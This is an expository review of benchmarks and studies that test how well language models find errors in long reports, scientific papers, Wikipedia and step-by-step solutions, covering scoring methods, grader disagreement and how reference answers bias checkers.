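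Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors" in their research methods. Gemma 3 27B answered "yes" for 97–100% of the articles in each journal. For *Humanities*, its rate was 97%, while GPT-OSS 120B's was 58%, so the answer depended heavily on the model. Thelwall also checked some of the errors the models reported in 30 articles. Some were not errors, some were real but trivial, such as a missing decimal point, and two were plausible but too complex for him to settle.

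The "yes" may still have been correct for most of these articles. But only the errors listed after it are useful to a reader, so anyone testing a model on real documents has to grade the list.

### Planting errors in long reports

FIND, the benchmark by Lovering and colleagues, works this way. Its 375 test documents have a median length of about 35,000 tokens, or 60 pages. Creating, annotating and reviewing each planted error took two hours on average.

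Of the planted errors, 204 are numeric. In one school district's enrollment table, for example, the total is 5,155 but the rows add up to 5,208. Another 63 are conceptual, such as a sentence that classifies revenue due in more than a year as a short-term liability. The other 108 are structural, such as a reference to the wrong table.

GPT-5 did best of the eleven models in the original study, finding 64% of the planted errors. Kensho, the company that built FIND, reports 76% for the later GPT-5.5 in *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026).

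| Documents | Mean length (tokens) | GPT-5, span overlap | GPT-5, judge | GPT-5.5, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labor statistics reports | 10,000 | 43% | 87% | 92% |
| Reports on pending bond deals | 12,000 | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 42% | 73% | 84% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 27% | 43% | 60% |
| Nonfiction books | 109,000 | 18% | 52% | 63% |
| All | 63,000 | 33% | 64% | 76% |

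Both models did worst on the two groups with the longest documents. After allowing for the source and the type of error, Lovering and colleagues found that GPT-5's score fell by 2.6 points for every additional 10,000 tokens. In 78 of the documents, none of the models in the study found the error. These documents had a median length of about 76,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the others, and a larger share of their errors were structural (45% against 25%).

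### Why GPT-5 scores 64% by one measure and 33% by another

The 64% is the LLM judge's score, and the 33% is the overlap between GPT-5's quotations and the experts' spans. Much of the gap can come from the way GPT-5 quotes. In the free-cash example from the section on scoring, the experts marked five spans, one in the text and four short ones in the table. A model that quotes the sentence and the whole table row returns only two spans.

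The published averages allow a rough estimate of what this costs. GPT-5 cited 2.5 spans of about 26 tokens per conflict, or 64 tokens in all. The answer key has about 5 spans of 11 tokens, or 55 in all. The scorer pairs each cited span with at most one span in the key, so 2.5 cited spans can match about 27 tokens of the key:

precision = 27/64 ≈ 0.43, recall = 27/55 ≈ 0.5, F1 ≈ 0.46

If GPT-5 had an overlap score of 0.46 on the 64% of documents where the judge accepted its answer, and zero on the rest, its average would be about 0.30. Its actual average is close to that, at 0.33, so the low score does not show that GPT-5 often cited the wrong place.

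The overlap score is still useful for comparing answers. Lovering and colleagues graded the evidence in 141 responses by hand. Given one response with good evidence and one with bad evidence, the strict score is higher for the one with good evidence about 88% of the time.

### Errors nobody planted

Many of GPT-5's suggestions did not match a planted error. To find out whether these suggestions pointed to real errors, Lovering and colleagues had people grade GPT-5's output on 200 documents: 25 from each of FIND's five sources, 25 financial reports with long tables, and 50 research papers on language processing.

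| Documents | Suggestions judged real | Judged real or helpful |
|---|---|---|
| FIND's own documents | 52.5% | 66.6% |
| Financial reports with long tables | 50.5% | 56.6% |
| Papers with an error the authors later fixed | 70.1% | 90.7% |
| Other research papers | 72.1% | 91.9% |

GPT-5 made 208 suggestions about the research papers. Twelve matched errors corrected in later versions. Of the remaining 196, the graders accepted 136 as previously unreported errors, nearly three per paper. In one paper, a results table listed a precision of 43.24, a recall of 48.07 and an F1 of 63.66, which is impossible because F1 always lies between the other two.

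Most of the errors were minor, and none in the research papers changed a conclusion. They still matter for scoring, because a test that counted every unplanned suggestion as false would have wrongly marked more than half of GPT-5's suggestions.

### Experts disagree about what counts

The graders could mark each suggestion as a real inconsistency, not an inconsistency, or unsure. The financial experts at first agreed on only 58.8% of the suggestions, for a kappa of 0.31. On the research papers, two of the study's authors agreed on 67.8%, for a kappa of 0.38. These kappas imply that the agreement expected by chance was about 40% for the experts and 48% for the authors. Both groups then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

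The precision of 52.5% is uncertain because the experts had to settle about four in ten grades by discussion, and a stricter or more lenient group could have reached a quite different total. The LLM judge's much higher kappa of 0.96 measured agreement on the easier task of matching answers to a known error.

Lovering and colleagues ran into borderline cases when they checked drafts of their own paper with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models found five real errors that the researchers had missed. Gemini also flagged the claim that a model misses "almost half" of the errors, because that model finds 64% of them. The researchers considered the phrase fair but the comment helpful. In another comment, Gemini flagged that the abstract mentioned 196 suggestions while a table implied 208. Both numbers were right, but a reader could not reconcile them because the abstract left out the 12 known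 errors without explanation. Two careful graders could easily disagree about whether that is an inconsistency.

### Errors that authors have admitted

One way to avoid such disputes is to use only errors that a paper's own authors have acknowledged. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, did this for SPOT, a benchmark of 83 scientific papers with 91 errors. They started with withdrawn preprints and with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could detect it from the paper alone. Of the 91 errors, 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

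The models received the full text and images and listed the errors they found. An answer counted only if it named the right location and an LLM judge agreed that it described the known error. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Over four runs, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs at least once, but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures.

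SPOT counts every report outside its answer key as false, so o3's 6.1% precision is the share of its reports that matched the key, not the share that were true. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) makes the same point. The published rates imply that o3 made about 315 reports per run, nearly four per paper. Even if these had included all 91 known errors, its precision would have been 29%.

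Even so, most of the reports that experts examined outside the answer key were wrong. Son and colleagues asked specialists to review o3's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports on a few withdrawn papers in mathematics and materials science. The specialists found only one genuine error that was not in the key, a surface area given in square centimeters instead of square meters. A yes/no test would have given both models full marks for one of the mathematics papers, even though they reported errors only in Section 3, the one part that the actual gap in the proof did not affect.

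Newer systems do much better on at least some of SPOT. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single call. Google's tool, which divides a paper into segments and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%). These figures are not comparable with o3's 21.1%, because o3 was relatively good at finding this type of error and the grader accepted any logically equivalent description. The test also did not measure how many false errors the systems reported.

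### Mistakes in published AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. One copy of GPT-5 listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or numbers that did not match, and a second copy removed those it considered false alarms. After this filtering, the papers had an average of 4.66 flagged mistakes each, and 99.2% had at least one, so a yes/no verdict from this system would hardly distinguish one paper from another.

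To measure precision, the researchers checked all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. In one paper, a faulty step in a probability argument invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. But most of the confirmed mistakes were minor.

The 83.2% may not hold for all 2,500 papers. The 60 papers came only from those in which the system had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, which made up 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they had appeared. Flags on the other papers may be less reliable. The study's authors also graded the flags themselves and do not report how often two people would have agreed on whether a flag was real.

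In *PRISMM-Bench*, Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers had pointed out a mismatch involving a figure, table or equation in 17.0% of submissions to one AI conference. They turned 384 such mismatches into multiple-choice questions. In a pilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right description of the mismatch 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper, compared with 25% by chance. The same model had generated the answer options, which people then refined, and the options' length and phrasing helped to give the answer away. Rewriting the options in a uniform structured format reduced the model's accuracy without the paper to 34.0%. Even when a test uses real errors, surface cues in the answer options can therefore help a model choose the right answer.

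### Contradictions between Wikipedia articles

A statement can also conflict with something in another document. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a system that takes a single fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for passages that contradict it. In one case it found an article that dates the title of a French duchy to 1515 and a table elsewhere in Wikipedia that dates it to 1492.

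CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of these. The study therefore estimates that at least 3.3% of facts in English Wikipedia (23 of 700) contradict another fact. This is a lower bound because it leaves out contradictions that CLAIRE missed. The sample is also small, and the 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, so 1.6% is the safest lower bound.

The researchers then used CLAIRE to help people label 955 facts for a benchmark called WikiCollide. About a third of the facts are inconsistent, and each of these comes with the passages that contradict it. For each fact labeled consistent, annotators read an average of 21 passages, but they could not rule out a contradiction elsewhere in Wikipedia. Given one inconsistent and one consistent fact from the test set, CLAIRE with GPT-4o scored the inconsistent one higher about 75% of the time.

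That is too unreliable for automatic corrections, but it can still help an editor who checks the evidence. In a study, eight experienced Wikipedia editors identified 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines, chatbots or other tools of their choice.

### Recall when nobody knows all the errors

Checking the problems a model reports shows how many are real, but recall also depends on the errors it missed. Planting errors makes it possible to measure recall on those errors because their number is known, but it leaves precision unmeasured. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten papers, notes that measuring precision would require experts to verify every reported problem.

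Bianchi and colleagues measured their system's precision and recall on different papers. To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers they had helped write, and the system found 60% of them. The system flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, with a precision of 0.832. If its precision holds for all papers and it finds the same share of natural mistakes as planted ones, the average paper contains 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes.

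FIND shows that the first of these assumptions can fail badly. GPT-5 found 64% of the planted errors, but only 7% of the errors that analysts had come across in their work in 45 other financial reports. Most of these were wrong sums in long tables, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, found 11% of them. Yet about half of GPT-5's suggestions on such reports pointed to real errors. A user who saw only the suggestions would have no reason to suspect that the model had missed almost all the errors the analysts knew about.

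Errors that people have already found are not a fair sample either, because people and models probably both notice the obvious errors first. GPT-5 found the known error in 12 (48%) of the 25 research papers whose authors had later corrected one. If GPT-5 and the authors noticed errors independently, its recall for all errors in those papers would also be about 48%. The graders accepted about 68 of its suggestions there, so the papers would contain roughly 140 errors in total, or nearly six each. GPT-5's actual recall is probably lower, which would mean the papers contain more errors than that.

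### The cost of checking false alarms

Lovering and colleagues argue that even an imprecise model can help, since inconsistencies are often hard to find but easy to verify. A reader can confirm a wrong total by adding up a column, for example. But a false alarm can take longer to rule out, because the passage that resolves the apparent conflict may not be among those the model cites.

For example, o3 mistook two acid concentrations in a chemistry paper for a contradiction. The paper recommended 0.006–0.016 M and reported using 0.2 M in its experiments, but the lower figure referred to the final mixture and the higher one to the acid before mixing. The paper never wrote out the calculation that connects them. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes similar mistakes in checks of documents that set out how an AI model should behave.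 Models identified a tension between two rules but missed a nearby exception that resolved it.

Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are real, *a* the time needed to confirm a real error and *b* the time needed to dismiss a false alarm. For each real error, there are (1 − *p*)/*p* false alarms, so

checking time per real error = *a* + *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*

The table assumes that confirming an error takes 5 minutes and dismissing a false alarm takes 15. Any suggestion that the graders did not confirm counts as a false alarm, even if they found it helpful.

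| Suggestions checked | Share confirmed | False alarms per real error | Time per real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, AI papers | 83% | 0.2 | 8 minutes |
| FIND, research papers | 69% | 0.4 | 12 minutes |
| FIND's own documents | 52.5% | 0.9 | 19 minutes |
| CLAIRE, Wikipedia facts | 52% | 0.9 | 19 minutes |
| Model specifications, simplest rule-by-rule check | 1.4% | 73 | 18 hours |

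When about half of a model's suggestions are correct, checking them seems well worth the effort for a financial report. Experts told Lovering and colleagues that checking the tables in such a report by hand takes about four hours. But checking only the model's suggestions does not replace a full check by hand, because the models missed most of the known errors in long tables.

Mathematical criticisms probably take the most effort to check, and they can be among the least reliable. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel judged the problems that AI reviewers reported in papers without planted errors. The panel rejected 67% of the strongest systems' mathematical criticisms of machine learning papers and 30% of their mathematical criticisms of astrophysics papers, but only 3% of their general criticisms.

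Running a model repeatedly finds more errors but also produces more issues to check. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists 10 issues per run, with a 10% chance that the list includes a critical error. Someone would have to check about 100 issues to find one such error.

People may still accept many false alarms if the real errors matter enough to them. Jayaram and colleagues offered Google's tool to authors before they submitted papers to two computer science conferences. Over 90% of the authors who answered a survey called the feedback very or mostly helpful, although only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said it was mostly or entirely factual. The tool had reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, but the survey drew only 857 responses, so satisfied authors may be overrepresented. Authors also know their own papers, so they can dismiss a mistaken criticism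 more quickly than an outside reviewer could.

The false-alarm rate alone does not show how many false alarms readers must dismiss. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a more structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's criticisms of machine learning papers from 131 to 69. The number that were clearly false fell from 12 to 9, so readers had fewer to dismiss. The false share still rose from 9% to 13%, because the other criticisms fell by about half, from 119 to 60.

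## Finding the first false step in a worked solution

Tests based on worked solutions give a model a numbered solution and ask whether it contains an error (the verdict) and, if so, which step is the first false one (the evidence). The earliest error matters most because later steps build on it.

Here is an invented example. A lighthouse keeper has three 14 kg sacks of flour and uses half a kilogram a day. How many weeks will the flour last? A model writes:

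1. Three sacks of 14 kg weigh 48 kg.
2. At half a kilogram a day, 48 kg lasts 96 days.
3. A week has seven days, so 96 days is 12 weeks.

Step 1 is false because the sacks weigh 42 kg. Step 3 is also false because 96 days is nearly 14 weeks. The two mistakes happen to cancel out, so the solution still reaches the right answer, 12 weeks. Step 2 is harder to classify because the division is right but the keeper's flour will not last 96 days. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask only for the earliest error because people can disagree about whether a step is correct when it depends on a false one.

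A checker that cites step 3 has found a real mistake but gets no credit for locating the first one. Comparing only the final answer with the correct one will reveal no error. The test covers the argument as written, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer.

### From sorting words to Olympiad problems

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, an early test of this kind beyond mathematics. It was built from 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or closing a sequence of brackets. A model had to name the first mistaken step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% right overall.

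A model could score much better on verdicts than on locations. On word sorting, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts predicted whether the final answer was wrong with a weighted F1 of 88, but it gave the right location for only 36% of the solutions. The 88 is also less impressive than it seems, because 85% of the solutions had wrong answers, so a program that always reported a mistake would have scored 78.

Tyen and colleagues also showed that knowing the location of the first mistake helps a model correct its answer. They told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was and had it continue from there with a different step. This corrected 18–44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5–22% when it restarted from a random step.

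Newer models have largely overcome the difficulty on these simple tasks. When von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) reran the test in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, OpenAI's o3 gave the right location for 83–92% of the solutions on four of the tasks and 64% on word sorting. GPT-4's scores ranged from 17% to 62%. Training a model to reason before it answers seems to help a lot. The "thinking" version of one small Qwen model scored 51% on word sorting, compared with 3% for the ordinary version.

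ProcessBench moved the test to harder mathematics. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions that twelve open models had written to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to Olympiad questions. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error in each. The score combines two rates. If *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which a model names the right step, and *b* the share of clean solutions that it accepts, then

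score = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

This is the benchmark's F1, which differs from the F1 used for verdicts. A program that accepts every solution has *a* = 0 and scores 0, whereas a program that accepts every story scores 0.5 on the plot-hole test by Ahuja and colleagues.

| Source of the problems | Right answers that hid an error | GPT-4o's score | o1-mini's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 79.2 | 93.2 |
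| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% | 63.6 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 51.4 | 87.2 |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiads) | 51.8% | 53.5 | 82.4 |

As the second column shows, about half of the solutions with a right final answer on the hardest problems contained a false step, so a right answer was almost no evidence that the argument was sound.

This also affects how developers train checkers. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. One such model, Math-Shepherd, learned from automatic labels that rate a step by how often solutions continuing from it reach the right answer. It averaged 31.5 on ProcessBench, while a model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels for each step averaged 56.5. They suspect that the automatic labels are less reliable because solutions with errors can still reach the right answer.

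*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) uses ProcessBench's score and reports the two rates separately where the labels allow it.

### Longer solutions and the work of agents

The solutions in ProcessBench average between five and nine steps. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduced DeltaBench to test critics on the much longer reasoning that models like o1 write before they answer. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), DeltaBench has 1,236 items on science, programming and general reasoning. *Reasoning Jury* uses it alongside a newer set of solutions with human labels for every step.

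AI agents, which use tools to work through a task, produce even longer records. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled 81.6% of individual steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six models could find the step at which a long agent run had gone wrong. On software engineering tasks, GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. That window covers up to seven steps, so some of the improvement is due to chance. The models were better at judging whether a run had failed than at locating the failure.

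Length probably isn't the whole explanation. *C2-Faith* (2026) planted a bad step in chains of reasoning, and all three of its judge models detected an error more often than they located it, even when any answer within two steps of the planted one counted as correct.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) connect the problem to *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people find hard to check. Many proposals help a judge, for example with a critique by another model or a debate between two models. Studies of these proposals have mostly counted correct verdicts and much less often checked whether a judge who rejects a flawed solution has identified the true flaw. Recchia and colleagues therefore assembled five expert-annotated datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban.

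They focus on errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong. This is sensible for studying harmful mistakes, but it lets a judge who knows the right conclusion reject a flawed solution without reading any of the steps.

### Checking physics with and without the answer

Benchmarks come with answer keys, and it seems natural to give the key to the checker as well. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether this makes a model better at checking an argument or just lets it compare conclusions. Their 79 physics questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions written to be very hard for AI systems. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one numbered solution per question, which gave 237 solutions with natural errors:

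- 130 had a right answer and no false step
- 83 had a wrong answer and at least one false step
- 24 had a right answer but hid a false step

Eight models, which may overlap with the earlier ones, then checked the solutions under several conditions. In the first, the checker saw only the question and the solution. In the second, it also saw the reference answer, with a warning that the answer might be wrong. In the third, it was told that the reference answer was correct and that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step. In the fourth, the checker first gave a verdict without the reference answer, then was shown the answer, certified as correct, and could revise its verdict.

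*Exact localization* is the overall hit rate applied to steps, meaning the share of all 107 flawed solutions in which a checker named the right step.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Exact localization |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer (average of eight models) | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Unverified answer (average) | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Certified answer (average) | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Certified answer after a first verdict (average) | 0.783 | 0.418 |
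| Rule that only compares final answers | 0.888 | 0 |

The last row is a simple program that reads none of the steps and flags a solution if its final answer differs from the certified one. It flags all 83 solutions with wrong answers and misses the 24 hidden errors, so its sensitivity is 83/107 = 0.776. It never flags a clean solution, so its specificity is 1, and the average of the two is 0.888. The program beats the average checker in every condition.

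Certification improved localization, but mostly because the checkers flagged more of the flawed solutions. Their average sensitivity rose from 0.619 to 0.836, while the share of correctly flagged solutions in which they also named the right step (localization divided by sensitivity) rose only from about 42% to 45%. Many of the additional flags cited a step after the first error, and the share of flawed solutions in which this happened rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. A checker that started from the wrong conclusion and worked backwards would produce this pattern, though Yeadon and colleagues note that their design cannot confirm this explanation.

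### The answer helps only when it is wrong

Most of the improvement came from flawed solutions with a wrong final answer. Certification raised the share of these that were flagged by 0.299 on average. Among flawed solutions with a right final answer, the share changed by −0.083, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.196 to +0.030. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 24 such solutions. Certification may have lowered the share somewhat or made no difference, but there is no sign that it helped.

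Giving checkers the certified answer also made weak and strong ones look alike on solutions with wrong answers. Without the certified answer, Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 0.528, close to chance, and Claude Fable 5 had 0.844. With it, Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% of the wrong-answer solutions and Claude Fable 5 flagged 98.8%.

The results were similar when checkers could revise an earlier verdict. On average, they flagged 93.8% of the previously passed solutions with a wrong answer, but only 18.0% of those with a hidden error.

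Most of the hidden errors were not serious. In 8 of the 24 solutions, the error was in a line of reasoning that the model later repaired or abandoned. Another 7 contained a false side remark, and 7 had a calculation error that did not affect the result. In one of the last 7, the same wrong factor entered two parts of a calculation and canceled out when they were multiplied.

Only two solutions reached the right answer by an argument that failed to support it. One question asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The solution said "down" because the amplitude falls, but the frequency falls for another reason. Missing such errors doesn't affect a user who only wants the answer. The errors matter more to someone who wants to rely on the argument, or who is using harmless mistakes to study whether a checker could catch a harmful process behind an acceptable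 result.

### Certifying the wrong answer

Solutions with wrong answers may differ from those with hidden errors in other ways, such as how obvious the error is. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, keeping the solutions the same and changing only the certified answer. They used seven of the eight checkers, leaving out Kimi K3 because its randomness setting could not be turned off.

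For 82 solutions with a wrong answer, the prompt presented that answer as correct. The share of solutions flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when the prompt gave the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when it gave no answer. Strong checkers were also affected. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the solutions in this comparison when given no answer, but 19.2% when the wrong answer was presented as correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 84.1% to 26.8%.

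The false certificate even made checkers miss errors they could otherwise find. In 177 cases, a checker correctly identified the first false step when it had no reference answer. In these cases, it passed the solution only 2 times when the true answer was certified, but 98 times when the solution's own wrong answer was certified.

In the reverse experiment, the prompt for each of 50 clean solutions presented another model's wrong answer to the same question as correct. This increased the flagged share by 0.580. In 199 cases, a checker flagged a clean solution that it had passed when given the true answer. In 165 of these (82.9%), it placed the error in the middle of the reasoning, not in the conclusion. The solutions were sound according to the key, so the checkers were reporting errors that did not exist.

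Asking a model for evidence therefore does not stop it from inventing an error. If it already treats the conclusion as wrong, it can label a step false to fit that judgment.

A checker can reasonably use a certified answer. In this dataset, 107 of the 237 solutions (45%) contained an error. Errors appeared in 24 of the 154 solutions (16%) whose answer matched the true one, and in all of the rest. A checker that relies on the certified answer should therefore be much more likely to pass a solution that agrees with it. But it is a mistake to treat the resulting score as a measure of how well the model checks reasoning.

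Wrong reference answers also occur outside experiments. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. They corrected these answers before the main experiment, but a test that used the original key would have made its checkers more likely to accept some wrong solutions and reject some right ones.

### The strongest checkers without the answer

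The averages hide large differences between models. This table gives each checker's verdicts when it had no reference answer.

| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 |
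| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 |

Claude Fable 5 flagged nearly three quarters of the flawed solutions and only about 4% of the clean ones. With so few false alarms, few of its correct flags could have been lucky guesses. Kimi K3 would probably have done better if the researchers had not limited its reasoning to save money.

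It is less clear how often the best checkers named the right step, because Yeadon and colleagues report a number for exact localization only as an average over all eight models and plot the individual results in a graph. A checker cannot locate an error in a solution it passes, so Claude Fable 5's localization is at most 0.726.

A correct verdict also doesn't show that the model checked each step. A strong model can solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the one in the solution. The published rates are consistent with this happening some of the time. Claude Fable 5 flagged about 83% of the solutions with wrong answers, and the counts imply that it flagged no more than about half of those with hidden errors. But most of the hidden errors were minor, which could explain the difference equally well.

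Yeadon and colleagues also had the models check each solution one step at a time, without seeing what came next. A system that monitors an AI while it works would be in this position. Average balanced accuracy was 0.614 and exact localization 0.196, both lower than when the checkers read the whole solution. Part of the difficulty is that false alarms accumulate. If a checker wrongly objects to each sound step with probability *e*, independently of the others, it clears a clean solution of *n* steps with probability

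(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 5% and *n* = 10, this is only 60%. Tyen and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2023, when models cleared fewer error-free solutions if asked about every step separately. Claude Fable 5 largely avoided the problem, clearing 96.7% of the error-free solutions.

### When experts disagree about the first false step

A low localization score is weak evidence about a checker if experts cannot agree on the right step either. The answer key for the physics solutions came from two independent sources. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, defended its labels against objections from GPT-5.5, and gave a final verdict after seeing GPT-5.5's labels. The lead author settled disagreements without knowing which source had proposed which label.

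For solutions labelled by both sources, the labels agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 79.3% of the time on whether there was any error. Where both labels marked a step, it was the same step in only 51.4% of cases, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. In a pilot study with six human annotators, pairs agreed on the exact step 43.4% of the time.

Much of the disagreement in the pilot concerned exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach, sees that it fails and drops it. Under the final rules, this is not an error, but a false statement made along the way is. The rules also count a false step that did not affect the solution's final answer. If step 2 misstates the height from which an object falls, and an unrelated mistake in step 7 determines the final answer, the checker should name step 2. A checker that looks for the mistake that made the final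 answer wrong will name step 7 and score zero.

Yeadon and colleagues offer two replies. The first concerns near misses. If the checkers had found the right error but placed it one step off, accepting neighbouring steps should have helped them more than it would help a random guesser. It did not. Without the reference answer, the wider window raised average localization by 0.111, but it would have raised the score of randomly placed flags by 0.136. After correction for chance with the skill formula, the scores were almost the same:

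| | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.199 | 0.201 |
| Certified answer | 0.306 | 0.321 |

They also examined the 19 solutions in which the physicists and the AI models named the same step as the final key. Average localization on these was 0.382 without the answer and 0.632 with it. Certification still helped, so disputed labels did not create that effect.

These replies support the comparison between conditions more strongly than they support the absolute scores. The chance correction shows that the checkers' mistakes were not mainly off by one step, but it cannot show that the key is right when two defensible candidates lie several steps apart. Localization was also higher on the 19 undisputed solutions than on the full set (0.382 against 0.261). Some of that difference probably comes from doubtful labels, and some from people agreeing most readily on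 obvious errors. Even on the undisputed solutions, the checkers failed to name the first error in about six cases out of ten.

The average checker named the right step in about 42% of the flawed solutions it flagged, not far below the 51.4% agreement between the two sources of labels. A checker as good as either source might therefore score well below 100%. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the final key drew on both sources.

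The main swapped-answer result is more reliable because it depends on whether the final answer was wrong and whether the checker flagged the solution, not on which step was the first false one. The finding that checkers named errors in sound steps is less certain because it assumes that the clean solutions had no errors, and the two sources disagreed in about a fifth of cases about whether an error was present.

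Other test makers have dealt with disagreement by choosing easier material or discarding hard cases. The puzzles in BIG-Bench Mistake are so clear-cut that annotators agreed almost perfectly. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was at least 0.979 for each of the four tasks that people labelled. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts and added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. The first three experts were unanimous on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that they kept.

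Discarding disputed cases makes the answer key more reliable, but it probably also removes many of the hardest errors. The experts had reference solutions, because even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated without them. A model tested without reference solutions therefore faces a harder task than the experts did.

### Planted errors that leave the answer right

Planting the error avoids most disputes about where it is. Wang (2026) did this in *DATUM* with 283 solutions to questions about maps, such as which restaurant is nearest to a hotel. Each solution had the right final answer. A script changed one value in one statement, for example by multiplying a distance by 1.5 or reversing a compass direction, but left the final answer as it was, so comparing final answers would catch none of the errors.

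DATUM checks solutions using a language model and fixed rules. The model translates each statement into a formal claim, and a program recomputes the claim from the coordinates and other data supplied with the question. Wang compared DATUM with two language-model judges, one that labelled every sentence as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and one that read the solution as a whole.

| Checker | Named the altered statement | Wrongly rejected the final answer |
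|---|---|---|
| DATUM | 254 (90%) | 0 |
| Judge labelling every sentence | 229 (81%) | 68 (24%) |
| Judge reading the whole solution | 50 (18%) | 72 (25%) |

The prompts explain much of the gap, so the 18% is weaker evidence than it seems that models overlook errors unless they have to examine each sentence. The whole-solution judge was asked to decide whether the final answer was right, and to name a false sentence only if it rejected that answer. Because the final answer was right in every case, a judge that noticed the altered value and correctly accepted the answer had no place to report the error. The judge could name an error only in the 72 solutions that it wrongly rejected, and in 50 of those (69%) it named the altered sentence.

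The comparison between DATUM and the sentence-by-sentence judge is more informative, although the scoring slightly favours DATUM. DATUM gets credit for marking the altered statement as false even if it also marks others, while the judge has to identify that sentence as the first false one. The judge did about as well as DATUM on travel times and slightly better on distances, but it caught only 38 of 63 reversed compass directions, while DATUM caught 59. Of the 29 alterations that DATUM missed, 12 were hardly errors, because they changed a distance by an amount within the test's own tolerance.

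Some of the wrong rejections may have happened because judges treated a false step as proof of a false conclusion, which is the opposite of overlooking an error because the answer is right. But the judges also rejected many right answers in solutions with no planted errors. The rates published for these unaltered solutions imply that GPT-6 Sol rejected roughly 19% of the right answers with either prompt. If the same model judged the altered solutions, the planted errors may have added only about five or six percentage points.

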